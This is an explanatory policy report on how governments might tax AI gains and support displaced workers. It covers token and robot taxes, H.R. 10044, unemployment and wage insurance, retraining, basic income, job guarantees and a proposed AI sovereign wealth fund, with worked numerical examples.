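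Other economists justify a robot tax as a way to reduce inequality rather than to protect jobs. *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, models a government that can tax people according to income but not occupation. It could help people in routine jobs by taxing high earners more, but high earners would respond by working less. A robot tax narrows the pay gap directly, so the government can rely less on income tax. In the model, the best policy is to tax robots until today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, have retired. The tax should then end, because younger people can choose other work, and raising routine wages would draw some of them into declining occupations.

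In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning use evidence on how robots changed American wages to estimate that a tax on robots should be between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. Such a tax may shift some income to workers. A small tax does little damage, but the damage grows with the square of the rate.

| Tax on robots | Value of the shift to workers | Wasted output | Net gain |
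|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10% | 2 | 5 | −3 |

Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality rises. None of these economic models was built to study language models, and in all of them people still earn most of their income by working.

### What to tax when wages shrink

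Taxes on labour provide about three-quarters of federal tax revenue, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, an economist at the University of Virginia, ask what would replace that revenue. *Public finance in the age of AI*, their working paper (cited here as Korinek), divides the problem into two periods. As AI displaces workers, governments can rely more on taxing consumer spending, because the owners of AI pay such a tax whenever they buy something for themselves.

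Later, AI systems might produce most of the economy's output and use much of it to build more AI systems. Human spending would then be a small part of the economy, so a government would have to tax the AI systems or their owners directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to managing a fishery, where a larger catch today leaves fewer fish to breed. Suppose AI capital worth 100 would grow by 10 percent a year untaxed. Taking 8 percent of it each year raises 8 in the first year and slows growth to 2 percent, while taking 4 percent raises 4 and slows growth to 6 percent. After 18 years, the lower rate raises more money every year. The right rate depends on how patient people are and whether they need the money now.

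For now, Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing the AI that households buy. In Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, they argue that a token tax (a tax on the small units of text or data that AI models process and providers sell) can work like an ordinary sales tax if businesses are exempt. A family would pay it on a chatbot subscription, but a furniture maker using AI to plan deliveries would not. The exemption follows Diamond and Mirrlees, but it leaves most of the AI that replaces workers untaxed, because employers buy it.

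### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

The best-developed token tax proposal in Congress covers business use. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, all Democrats, introduced H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), on 6 August. It would impose an annual tax on companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

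Each company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger, according to the summary in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*:

- 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens it processes
- 3 percent of what it earns from AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies

These rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and both rise when it is higher. The bill measures unemployment by U-4, which adds to the official count people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. With official unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, the lowest rates would almost certainly apply.

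In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said he chose two bases so that companies could not escape the tax by changing the definition of a token. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion from AI and processes tokens worth $12 billion, because it gives some away to free users. At 4 percent unemployment, it would pay the larger of $240 million on its tokens and $300 million on its revenue. The token amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. If the same developer gave away more and processed tokens worth $18 billion, it would owe $360 million.

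Suppose unemployment reached 8 percent and, for illustration, both rates had doubled. The first developer would owe $600 million on the same business. If employers had also replaced enough workers to double the developer's revenue and token value, it would owe $1.2 billion.

All the money would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. It would make grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care and building homes, and up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training. At an assumed $80,000 per job including benefits, the developer's $300 million would fund 3,750 jobs. A million jobs would cost $80 billion, which at a 6 percent rate would require taxable AI sales of about $1.3 trillion a year. Michel cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending for 2027, but much of that is investment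 in chips and buildings, which would not count as revenue from AI services. The tax could therefore fund a large jobs programme only if AI became a far bigger business than it is now, which is also when displacement would be most likely.

Linking the tax to unemployment is the bill's cleverest feature because it requires no forecast of what AI will do. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, that the tax would raise little if predictions of mass job loss prove wrong. But an ordinary recession would trigger the tax just as strongly, and the higher costs could lead struggling firms to cut more staff. The slower hiring of young people would barely affect the tax because it has little effect on the overall unemployment rate.

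Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a separate rule because there may be no sale to tax. The company using such a model would pay, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Suppose an insurer installs one and stops replacing clerks who leave. Deciding whether and by how much it cut workforce costs would require knowing how many clerks it would have hired without the model. Researchers with payroll records for millions of people still disagree about how many workers companies would have hired without AI.

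### Other ways to tax the gains

Several politicians and business leaders want to tax something other than tokens, or to tax tokens at a different rate. Senator Ron Wyden proposes to end several tax breaks for data centres, including immediate deduction, and to tax their operators' gross receipts. Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax on AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Bill Gates wants to tax both tokens and robots because the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, says the company would pay a 10 percent token tax, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested 3 percent. Senator Bernie Sanders would instead collect a one-time tax, paid in company shares.

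Two surveys from October 2026 cover the wider range of proposals. Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur review the proposals and their stakes in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026). Ramzanali lists 34 taxes without recommending any, and groups them by target: data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, or income and wealth in general. The table compares H.R. 10044 with four of the main alternatives.

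| Tax | What it falls on | Who probably bears it | How to avoid it | Effect on innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044 | Token value or AI revenue | Mostly AI users where vendors compete | Bundle AI with other products; run open models in-house | Small at 2–3%, but raises the cost of every paid use |
| Data-centre tax | Electricity, equipment or receipts | Owners and cloud customers | Build abroad | Discourages building at home; a tax on electricity rewards efficiency |
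| Windfall profits tax | Profit above a normal return | Shareholders | Move profits abroad; inflate costs | Little on true windfalls; can deter risky projects |
| Higher capital gains tax | Profit from selling shares and other assets | Mostly wealthy shareholders | Keep assets until death | Probably modest; may reduce funding for start-ups |
| Consumption tax | Household spending | Consumers, including owners of capital | Difficult for ordinary purchases | Little, because businesses get a refund on what they buy |

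Data-centre taxes are the easiest to assess, because the buildings have electricity meters. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Representative Andrea Salinas wants to charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at sites above 1 megawatt and expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year would pay about $8.8 million, a small sum for a site that costs billions to build and equip. The tax makes most sense as a payment for costs that data centres impose on their neighbours. It is poorly suited to addressing job losses, because the electricity needed to do a clerk's work falls as chips improve.

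Wyden's plan to end tax breaks has some unlikely support. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute opposes blocking data centres but would start by removing their subsidies, because he expects companies to build them without subsidies. But the Tax Foundation, which usually favours lower taxes, objects to denying data centres a deduction that other businesses receive, and warns that some investment would move overseas.

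A windfall tax can deter investment, even though it is meant to take only profit beyond what a company needed to go ahead, because the chance of a very large profit may be what made a risky investment worthwhile. Suppose ten start-ups each spend 10, and one of them will earn 120 while the others earn nothing. Each has an expected return of 12, so investors go ahead. A 20 percent tax on the winner's profit of 110 takes 22, which lowers the expected return to 9.8, and nobody invests. If the government also refunds 20 percent of every loser's loss, the expected return is 11.6 and investors go ahead. A fair windfall tax therefore has to refund losses, which makes it expensive in the early years. Ramzanali notes that the leading AI developers are not yet profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, so any revenue from their profits is probably years away.

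The founders and investors of AI companies are already much richer. Wage earners pay tax every year, but investors pay tax on their gains only when they sell. ITEP, a research group that favours higher taxes on wealth, wants to change this. Suppose a founder's shares rise from $1 million to $1 billion and she never sells. She owes no tax on the gain, and when she dies her heirs can treat $1 billion as the shares' original price, so nobody ever pays income tax on that gain. Raising the tax rate alone would give her another reason not to sell. Taxing the gain at death, or as it builds up, would raise more money and be harder to avoid.

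In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel point out that an AI tax cannot both slow automation sharply and raise a lot of money, because if the tax drives customers away, little is left to tax. They cite projections by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI improves the federal budget in every scenario, though federal debt still rises from 101 percent of GDP to at least 126 percent within 30 years. Debt rises least when AI moves income from workers to owners. If the government taxed the owners' gains at ordinary income rates, debt would fall below today's level.

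Critics of higher taxes on capital argue that workers ultimately pay for them, because less investment means fewer tools, lower productivity and lower wages. This argument depends on production needing both people and machines. According to TaxProf Blog, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that with advanced AI and robots, production will no longer need people, so taxing capital would no longer hold wages down. The economist Brian Albrecht replies that the conventional view holds as long as machines have not taken over completely. Albrecht is right about 2026, when most firms still need people to use their machines, but the argument for capital taxes gets stronger as AI comes closer to doing every task.

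### Objections to a token tax

Tokens are a poor unit for a tax. Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and a model may produce thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before a short answer. A fixed charge per token would also become very large relative to the price as tokens get cheaper. H.R. 10044 avoids that problem by taxing value. It reduces the problem of counting tokens by adding revenue as an alternative base, but companies could still dispute how much of a $30 office software subscription pays for AI, or what a token is worth if nobody buys it. *Token Taxes* (2026) proposes audits that start with outside tests of a model and then inspect its inner workings if the numbers look wrong. Tax authorities handle similar disputes when multinational companies set prices between their own subsidiaries, though slowly and expensively.

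Users would bear much of the cost of a 3 percent tax on AI sales. If several vendors compete and charge little more than it costs to run their models, they would have to raise prices to cover the tax. The same value can also be taxed more than once as it passes through a chain of businesses. If a developer sells access for 100 to a software firm, which sells its own AI product for 200, taxing both sales at 3 percent brings in 9, while a company that did everything itself would owe 6. Albrecht considers taxes on computing power about as bad as a tax can be for this sort of reason. At 3 percent the harm is limited, since a firm that spends 2 percent of its budget on AI would have its costs rise by 0.06 percent. At several times that rate, Congress would need to give businesses credit for tax paid earlier in the chain.

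A token tax also treats an AI tool that helps a mechanic the same as one that replaces a clerk. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* stresses that AI does both, in ways that will keep changing. A small tax would also do little to protect Carla. If the AI system costs 10 and her wage is 40, a 3 percent tax raises the system's cost to 10.30 and her employer still buys it. The tax changes a decision only when AI saves less than 3 percent. It would stop some so-so automation, but also some helpful tools that barely pay for themselves. Casar's office says the bill would help cancel out the tax break for automating a job. Yet the employer's payroll tax alone is 7.65 percent of most wages, so a 3 percent charge on AI would close less than half that gap. Cutting payroll taxes would favour workers more directly, though the government would need to replace the lost revenue.

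The risk that AI moves abroad depends on where the government collects the tax. A tax on American data centres gives companies a reason to build elsewhere, and a tax on American developers gives customers a reason to use foreign ones. INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, a talk by Lucas Irwin, argues for collecting the tax at the point of sale, so that an American and a Chinese vendor would owe the same amount on a sale to an American customer. The European Union has charged value-added tax on digital services from foreign sellers since 2003, which shows that this can work for ordinary purchases. A sales tax would also give poorer countries revenue from AI that their people use but foreign companies develop and run. A firm that downloads a foreign model and runs it on its own computers would still escape the tax, and more employers will have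 that option as such models improve.

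## Income support, insurance and jobs for displaced workers

A 3 percent tax on AI could raise money to support Carla after she loses her job, though it would not save the job. The support she needs depends on the size of the shock. If similar jobs are available, an income for a few months may be enough. If the jobs still open to her pay much less, she needs help that continues after she starts work. If AI leaves too few jobs, she needs either an income without a job or a job that the government creates.

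### Help between jobs

American unemployment insurance replaces part of the pay of people who lose a job through no fault of their own, usually for up to 26 weeks. States run the system and fund it mainly by taxing employers, and their benefits differ widely. Florida pays at most $275 a week, which is less than a fifth of the former pay of someone who earned $80,000 a year, for as few as 12 weeks.

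The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* supports unemployment insurance mainly because it already exists in all 50 states. It also pays people whatever the reason for the layoff, so nobody has to prove that AI took their job. But many people never receive it. In 2022, only 26 percent of unemployed workers applied, according to government figures in Chao's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (2026). Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* finds that claims in 2026 did not rise along with unemployment. A layoff can also end a family's health insurance, because employers are the largest source of coverage for Americans under 65.

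The system does even less for graduates whom firms never hired. Equitable Growth points out that it excludes most people entering the labour market because benefits depend on past wages. Young people also show the clearest signs of harm so far. Denmark has partly closed this gap by letting graduates who join an unemployment fund within two weeks of finishing a course claim a reduced benefit without having held a job. Many Danish funds have ties to unions, and Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, wants American unions to run jobless benefits and retraining too. That would bring Carla into contact with a union for the first time, but it would also tie help for the unemployed to the political fight over unions.

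Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats proposed a more conventional change to unemployment insurance in October 2026. Their *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by 2028 and set minimum payments. It would also create a jobseeker allowance, a kind of benefit that advocates have long proposed for people without the work history that regular insurance requires.

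Market-oriented critics worry that longer benefits give people a reason to stay out of work. Solon and Gramm, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, warn that a bigger safety net could "idle millions of workers". How serious this is depends on the job market. A person who searches less stays unemployed longer when vacancies are plentiful, but when they are scarce, somebody else takes the job she didn't apply for and total employment hardly changes. Anthropic (2026), in a framework for policy on AI and jobs, cites studies of the 2008–09 recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to discourage job searching. That evidence supports extending benefits in a slump more than it supports long benefits at 4 percent unemployment.

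### Wage insurance

Displaced workers often lose more from lower pay in their next job than from the months they are unemployed, and unemployment benefits stop when they start work. Wage insurance is meant to compensate them for the lower pay.

Suppose a clerk who earned $80,000 takes a job at $60,000. A scheme that covers half the loss pays her $10,000 a year, which brings her income to $70,000 while the payments last. The design in Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016) caps payments at $200 a week, or about $10,000 a year, so she receives the full amount. If her new job paid only $40,000, half the loss would be $20,000, but the cap would limit her total income to about $50,000.

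The payment also gives people more reason to accept the first offer. If the clerk can start at $60,000 now or hold out for a job at $70,000, the second job would bring her an extra $10,000 a year without insurance but only $5,000 with it. Accepting the first offer is good if she would otherwise have waited for a job that never came, but less good if the job makes little use of her skills.

The strongest evidence on wage insurance comes from a programme for Americans who lost their jobs to foreign trade. If workers aged 50 or older took a new job that paid less than their old one, and no more than $50,000 a year, the programme paid them half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive used Census records to compare people just old enough to qualify with people slightly too young. Eligibility raised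 the chance of having a job by roughly 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. Eligible workers also earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time out of work. Savings on unemployment benefits and extra tax revenue together covered the programme's cost.

A Canadian trial had weaker results. It offered to cover three-quarters of displaced workers' drop in earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks, but they returned to work only slightly faster. Anthropic describes German evidence as less encouraging too.

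A generous scheme for office workers would also be unlikely to pay for itself. Paying the clerk $10,000 a year for two years would cost the government $20,000. For each week sooner that she returns to work, the government saves perhaps $450 in unemployment benefits and collects about $290 in tax, so the scheme breaks even only if it brings her back about 27 weeks earlier. If payments were capped at $10,000 in total, as in the trade programme, about 14 weeks would be enough. However, that programme would have excluded her because her new salary was above $50,000.

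#### Transition insurance

Robert Litan, an economist who has long promoted wage insurance, returned to the subject in October 2026 with *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026), a costed strategy for protecting workers from disruption caused by AI. Whether such a plan is affordable depends on who qualifies, how much it pays and for how long.

Deciding who is eligible is the hardest part. The trade programme required workers to show that imports had contributed to their layoff, and few of those who lost out received its benefits. In the areas hurt by Chinese imports, only 23 cents of each $58 in extra government transfers came from the trade programme. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) judges such efforts largely unsuccessful. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder. Carla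 might manage it, but a clerk whose employer lost customers to a rival with better software probably could not. A scheme that covers everyone laid off after a few years in a job would not need this proof, but it would also pay some people whom AI never affected.

The cost is moderate as long as most people find work. If a million new claimants a year each drew an average of $7,000 a year for two years, the annual bill would be $14 billion, or about $90 for every job on American payrolls. With five million new claimants a year, it would be $70 billion, or about $440 per job. Employers could pay through a payroll charge, as they do for unemployment insurance, but unlike general taxes or a tax on AI, that would make workers slightly more expensive relative to software.

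No version helps someone who cannot find a job at all, because the payments begin only when she starts work.

### What retraining can do

Many of the bills introduced in Congress on AI and jobs would fund training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Solon and Gramm object that earlier programmes did little for the people they were meant to help and raised costs for everyone else.

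The largest recent American trial gives them some support. The research firm Mathematica randomly varied the help people received at job centres in 28 areas. Career counselling and help with job search raised earnings modestly, but access to money for training had no measurable benefit within 30 months. That is a short time to judge training, because people give up wages while they study. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared trade-displaced workers whose applications for help went to lenient government investigators with those whose applications went to strict ones. The workers who got help, most of it training, gave up about $10,000 at first but had earned about $50,000 more after ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by then.

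Training works best when it is tied to employers who are hiring. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, reviews trials of programmes that screened applicants, taught them skills for a particular industry and helped them into jobs. Earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent. But the screening excluded people whom staff thought unlikely to finish, and the participants were mostly low-wage workers moving up, so a 50-year-old claims specialist who already earns $80,000 has less to gain.

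Training also does not create jobs, as the economist Kathryn Anne Edwards emphasises. Edwards (2026) would include it in a programme for the long-term unemployed, alongside help with moving to places that have more work and small investments for people starting a business. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), by Bruno Crépon and colleagues, tested job-search help for young, educated job seekers in France, varying the share who received it in each area. Those who got help found stable work sooner, but partly by taking jobs that similar people without help would have got, especially where jobs were scarce. If AI is reducing the number of openings for graduates, helping some of them search may mostly change which graduates are hired.

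In Jackson and Kanik's model, moving workers from jobs that compete with AI into jobs building it does not narrow the pay gap between the two groups while AI is spreading. Having more builders makes AI cheaper, which lowers pay for everyone who still competes with it. Retraining still helps the people who switch.

### Basic income

A basic income pays everyone a regular sum whether or not they work. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped fund, ran the largest American trial of recent years. It enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes in Illinois and Texas. From late 2020 it paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years, and paid the other 2,000 $50 a month as a comparison group.

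According to results published in 2024, recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, or roughly eight working days a year, and were 2 percentage points less likely to work. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients earned about $1,500 less a year, not counting the payments, so most of the $12,000 added to their income. They spent about $310 more a month, with the largest increases for food, rent and transport.

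The trial's payments discouraged some work but did not cause a mass withdrawal from it. The trial is a limited guide to what would happen if AI displaced millions of people. Recipients knew that the payments would end after three years, and few people would leave a career on those terms. Employers were also short of workers for much of the period, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund the experiment.

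Those taxes would be large. The United States has about 270 million adults, and paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, a little under half of what the federal government now spends. This gross figure overstates the burden, because many people would get back roughly what they paid in. Suppose adults earn $60,000 on average and a flat 20 percent tax pays for the scheme. Someone earning $30,000 pays $6,000 in tax and gains $6,000 overall, someone earning $60,000 breaks even, and someone earning $150,000 loses $18,000. But the 20 percent comes on top of existing taxes, and it reduces what people keep from an extra hour of work, even if they break even overall.

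Milton Friedman's negative income tax would involve much smaller sums. It might guarantee $12,000 to a person with no income and withdraw 50 cents for each dollar earned, so that payments stop at $24,000. This appeals to people who trust markets because it is simple, pays cash and does not regulate employers. But a low-paid worker keeps only half of any raise, before other taxes. No design can combine a generous minimum, a low cost and a strong incentive to work.

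The Argument rejects basic income for now because a new universal programme would need a huge budget and new administrative systems, while unemployment insurance is ready to expand. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) makes a left-wing case for existing programmes. Children, pensioners and full-time carers already live without wages, and rich countries know how to support them. He argues that productive technology makes such support easier to fund, though this holds only if the government can tax the technology's owners.

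### Public jobs

A job guarantee offers people work instead of cash support. Representative Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, reintroduced a resolution in 2026 calling for a federal guarantee of locally administered jobs paying at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). A year of full-time work at $25 an hour pays $52,000.

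The table shows rough gross costs if unemployment reached 10 percent, or about 17 million people. The estimates are based on the assumptions that unemployment benefits would average $450 a week and that half the unemployed would take a guaranteed job.

| Scheme | Recipients | Payment per year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits for everyone out of work | 17 million | $23,400 | $398 billion |
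| Wage insurance | 5 million back in work | $7,000 | $35 billion |
| Job guarantee, wages only | 8.5 million | $52,000 | $442 billion |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 270 million | $12,000 | $3,240 billion |

A job guarantee costs more per person than benefits do, but the public gets some work in return, such as child care or home repairs. It would also reach graduates who have never had a job. The biggest uncertainty is how many people would leave private employers for a guaranteed job. Half of American workers earned less than about $24 an hour in 2024, so a guarantee at $25 would compete with about half of existing jobs and could enroll far more people than just the unemployed. A lower wage would limit that effect but make the offer worth less to Carla. Local governments would also have to find useful work at short notice for millions of people, many of them trained for office jobs.

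Casar wants to fund a jobs programme with an AI tax. The programme could hire only as many people as its budget allowed, so it would not create an open-ended commitment.

Supporters of public jobs often share Sperling's view that people need work as well as money. A little evidence from Austria supports this. In 2020 the public employment service guaranteed a job to everyone who had been unemployed for over a year in Gramatneusiedl, a town near Vienna. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the programme and found that participants gained social contact, status and a more structured day as well as income and security. The town has only a few thousand people, and most participants had been out of work for a long time, so it is hard to say whether a laid-off programmer would feel the same about a guaranteed job.

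### Support that grows with unemployment

Because nobody knows how large the shock will be, several plans start small and expand automatically. Wyden's bill would extend benefits to 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Since the mid-1980s the national rate has been that high only after the 2008 financial crisis and early in the pandemic.

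The United States has a programme that automatically extends unemployment benefits, but its triggers work badly in a long slump. Under the main rule, a state's unemployment rate must be high and at least 20 percent above its level in the previous two years. If unemployment rises and then stays up, the state eventually fails the second condition, and the extra weeks of benefits end while jobs are still scarce. A permanent fall in the demand for labour would produce this pattern.

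Anthropic's framework covers a wider range of outcomes. The company sells AI, so it has an interest in solutions that let adoption continue, but its framework is among the most specific available.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Wage insurance, training tied to employers, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Automatic extension of unemployment benefits; monthly payments to people who have exhausted them and to new entrants who cannot find work |
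| Above historical peaks | Longer and broader support that moves towards the same amount for everyone; basic income and shares in AI companies as options to study |

At around 10 percent, Anthropic would also support rules that slow the displacement of workers, provided they applied to every firm. At the highest level, it argues that paying people in proportion to their old salaries becomes hard to defend, because a former lawyer might receive three times as much as a former receptionist for years, even though neither has any prospect of returning to their old job.

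Some early measures could do harm later. Wage insurance and credits for keeping staff both reward employment, which makes sense if the labour market will recover. If it won't, they keep people's incomes dependent on jobs that are disappearing, and Anthropic expects to phase some of them out. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* addresses the same problem with two parallel programmes. One insures displaced workers and helps them find new jobs. The other pays everyone a small dividend from a tax on the digital sector, and the government could raise the dividend if jobs became permanently scarce.

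### When the harm doesn't show up as unemployment

A trigger can fail because it measures the wrong thing. Slower hiring of graduates barely moves the unemployment rate, so a trigger based on that rate would not respond to it. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, would expand support when layoffs spike, which would miss these graduates because they were never laid off.

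Lower pay is even harder to detect. A study by José Azar and colleagues, which Chao cites, estimates that the arrival of ChatGPT cut average pay by 4.5 percent at firms that can substitute AI for labour, compared with firms that cannot. That is $2,700 a year for someone earning $60,000. Payroll data from ADP show much smaller differences in pay, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, it will not set off an unemployment trigger, and wage insurance will not cover it because the workers kept their jobs. These programs would also miss the loss when an employer uses the threat of automation to hold down wages.

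Anthropic recommends that governments also watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income. For graduates, a better trigger might be the gap in employment rates between people in their early twenties and people in their forties. But each extra indicator makes false alarms more likely. High oil profits can reduce labour's share, for example, and participation falls as the population ages. People who keep their jobs but lose pay need a different kind of support, such as a tax credit for low earners.

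Better data on how AI affects jobs would help. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report quarterly how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired or retrained, and how many positions they had left unfilled. Google has endorsed a bipartisan bill to gather data on AI's effects on the labour market, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*.

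The count of unfilled positions would be the most valuable but the least reliable, since a manager may not know whether she would have hired another clerk without AI. Companies that fear a tax or bad publicity may play down AI's role, while others exaggerate it. New York added a question about automation to its mass-layoff notices in 2025, and in the first months no employer answered yes. Such reports are useful as a rough signal, but it would be unwise to make benefits depend on them.

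### How much the winners would have to pay

Jackson and Kanik calculate the smallest transfer that would prevent anyone from losing. In the simplest version of their model there are two equal groups of workers. One competes with AI and the other builds it, and both earn 100 when firms begin to adopt AI. If AI then becomes *A* times as productive, pay in the first group falls to 100/√*A* and pay in the second rises to 100√*A*. The tax on the second group that brings the first back to 100 is

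t = 1/√A − 1/A

The table compares this break-even tax with the tax needed to give both groups the same income.

| AI productivity | Pay of workers who compete with AI | Pay of workers who build AI | Tax to restore losers to 100 | Builders' pay after that tax | Tax to share income equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 71 | 141 | 21% | 112 | 25% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 150 | 38% |
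| 9 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 233 | 44% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 325 | 47% |

The break-even tax, which prevents losses, rises at first because the losses grow quickly while the winners are not yet very rich. It peaks at 25 percent and then falls as AI improves further, because the winners' pay keeps growing but the losers can never lose more than 100. The tax for equal shares, which holds everyone's share of income constant, keeps rising. How high taxes have to go therefore depends on whether people think they are owed protection from losses or a constant share of income.

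These rates assume that no money is wasted in taxation. If a quarter of it were lost to administration and reduced work, the peak rate would be 33 percent. The rate would also be higher if workers who compete with AI outnumbered those who build it, as they do in reality. In practice, part of the tax could fall on owners of chips, energy and other scarce inputs, who gain from AI in the same way.

In the model, if a single company controlled AI, taxing only its profits would not at first raise enough to compensate the displaced workers. In one simulation, the profits became sufficient only when AI was almost six times as productive as at the start. Until then, the government would need to tax high earners too. In the table, the builders who pay 21 percent at the second step are only 12 percent better off than before AI, and many of them might not feel like winners.

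## Public shares in AI companies

Supporters of a tax on AI's winners may have to fight for it again after each change of government. If the public owned part of the AI companies, it would have a claim on their profits without a new tax. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues for spreading ownership more widely because, as income moves from labour to capital, people who live on wages receive a smaller share of what the economy produces.

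Suppose 100 people share an income of 10,000, with 6,000 from wages and 4,000 from capital. AI then raises the total to 12,000 but cuts labour's share from 60 to 40 percent. Average pay falls from 60 to 48, while capital income per person rises from 40 to 72. A worker who owns nothing loses 12. A public wealth fund, which holds shares or other assets for citizens, could pay her part of the extra 32 per person. To make up her whole loss, it would have to own 37.5 percent of the country's capital. With a 5 percent stake, it could pay her only 1.60 more than before.

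Many proposals combine this aim with giving the public a vote over what AI companies do, but a government can have either without the other. Non-voting shares pay a return but give the holder no say in company decisions. The federal government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto plant shutdowns and certain other decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2026) but gives it no part of the profits.

### What the Sanders bill would do

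Senator Bernie Sanders wants both returns and votes, on a very large scale. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced on 18 June, covers businesses with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from any of four activities:

- running AI data centres
- making chips and other equipment for AI
- developing or selling AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations
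- making advanced robots

Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the government held half of every class of its stock. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government's fund. Its existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company.

Sanders describes the tax as one-time, but it would also apply to shares that a company issues later, including those it gives to staff. The fund would receive one additional share for each new one. A company that underpaid would owe enough shares to bring the public stake to 60 percent. A company could not avoid the tax by moving its headquarters abroad if its managers and much of its business remained in the United States.

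Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. After that, the AI business could not lend to, own part of or share directors with a non-AI company. A company with other businesses could not own part of the AI business either, which would probably force Microsoft to give up its large stake in OpenAI. Ninety days is very short for such a break-up, since AT&T had almost two years to divide its telephone business after agreeing to do so in 1982.

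A seven-member commission would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. No more than four could come from one party. Members would serve for five years and could not own shares in the companies. The commission would also choose as many company directors as its shares allowed. Half the votes are enough to block a proposal that needs a majority, but not to pass one alone.

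The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not high returns. The directors it chose could pursue the required goals even if doing so reduced the company's profits. Sanders told Roll Call that the commission could work to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

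The commission would have that power over AI developers but not over most of their customers. It would have no vote, for example, at the insurer that employs Carla. If it stopped an American developer from selling claims software, the insurer might buy a foreign product or run an open model itself. Its votes would give the public more influence over decisions that developers make alone, such as whether a new model is safe to release.

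### Where the money would come from

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual payout from the fund could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The table shows the result for a population of 340 million.

| Case | Annual amount | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% payout, fund worth $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
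| 5% payout, share prices fall by a quarter halfway through the year | $306 billion | $901 |
| 5% payout, share prices a quarter lower all year | $263 billion | $772 |
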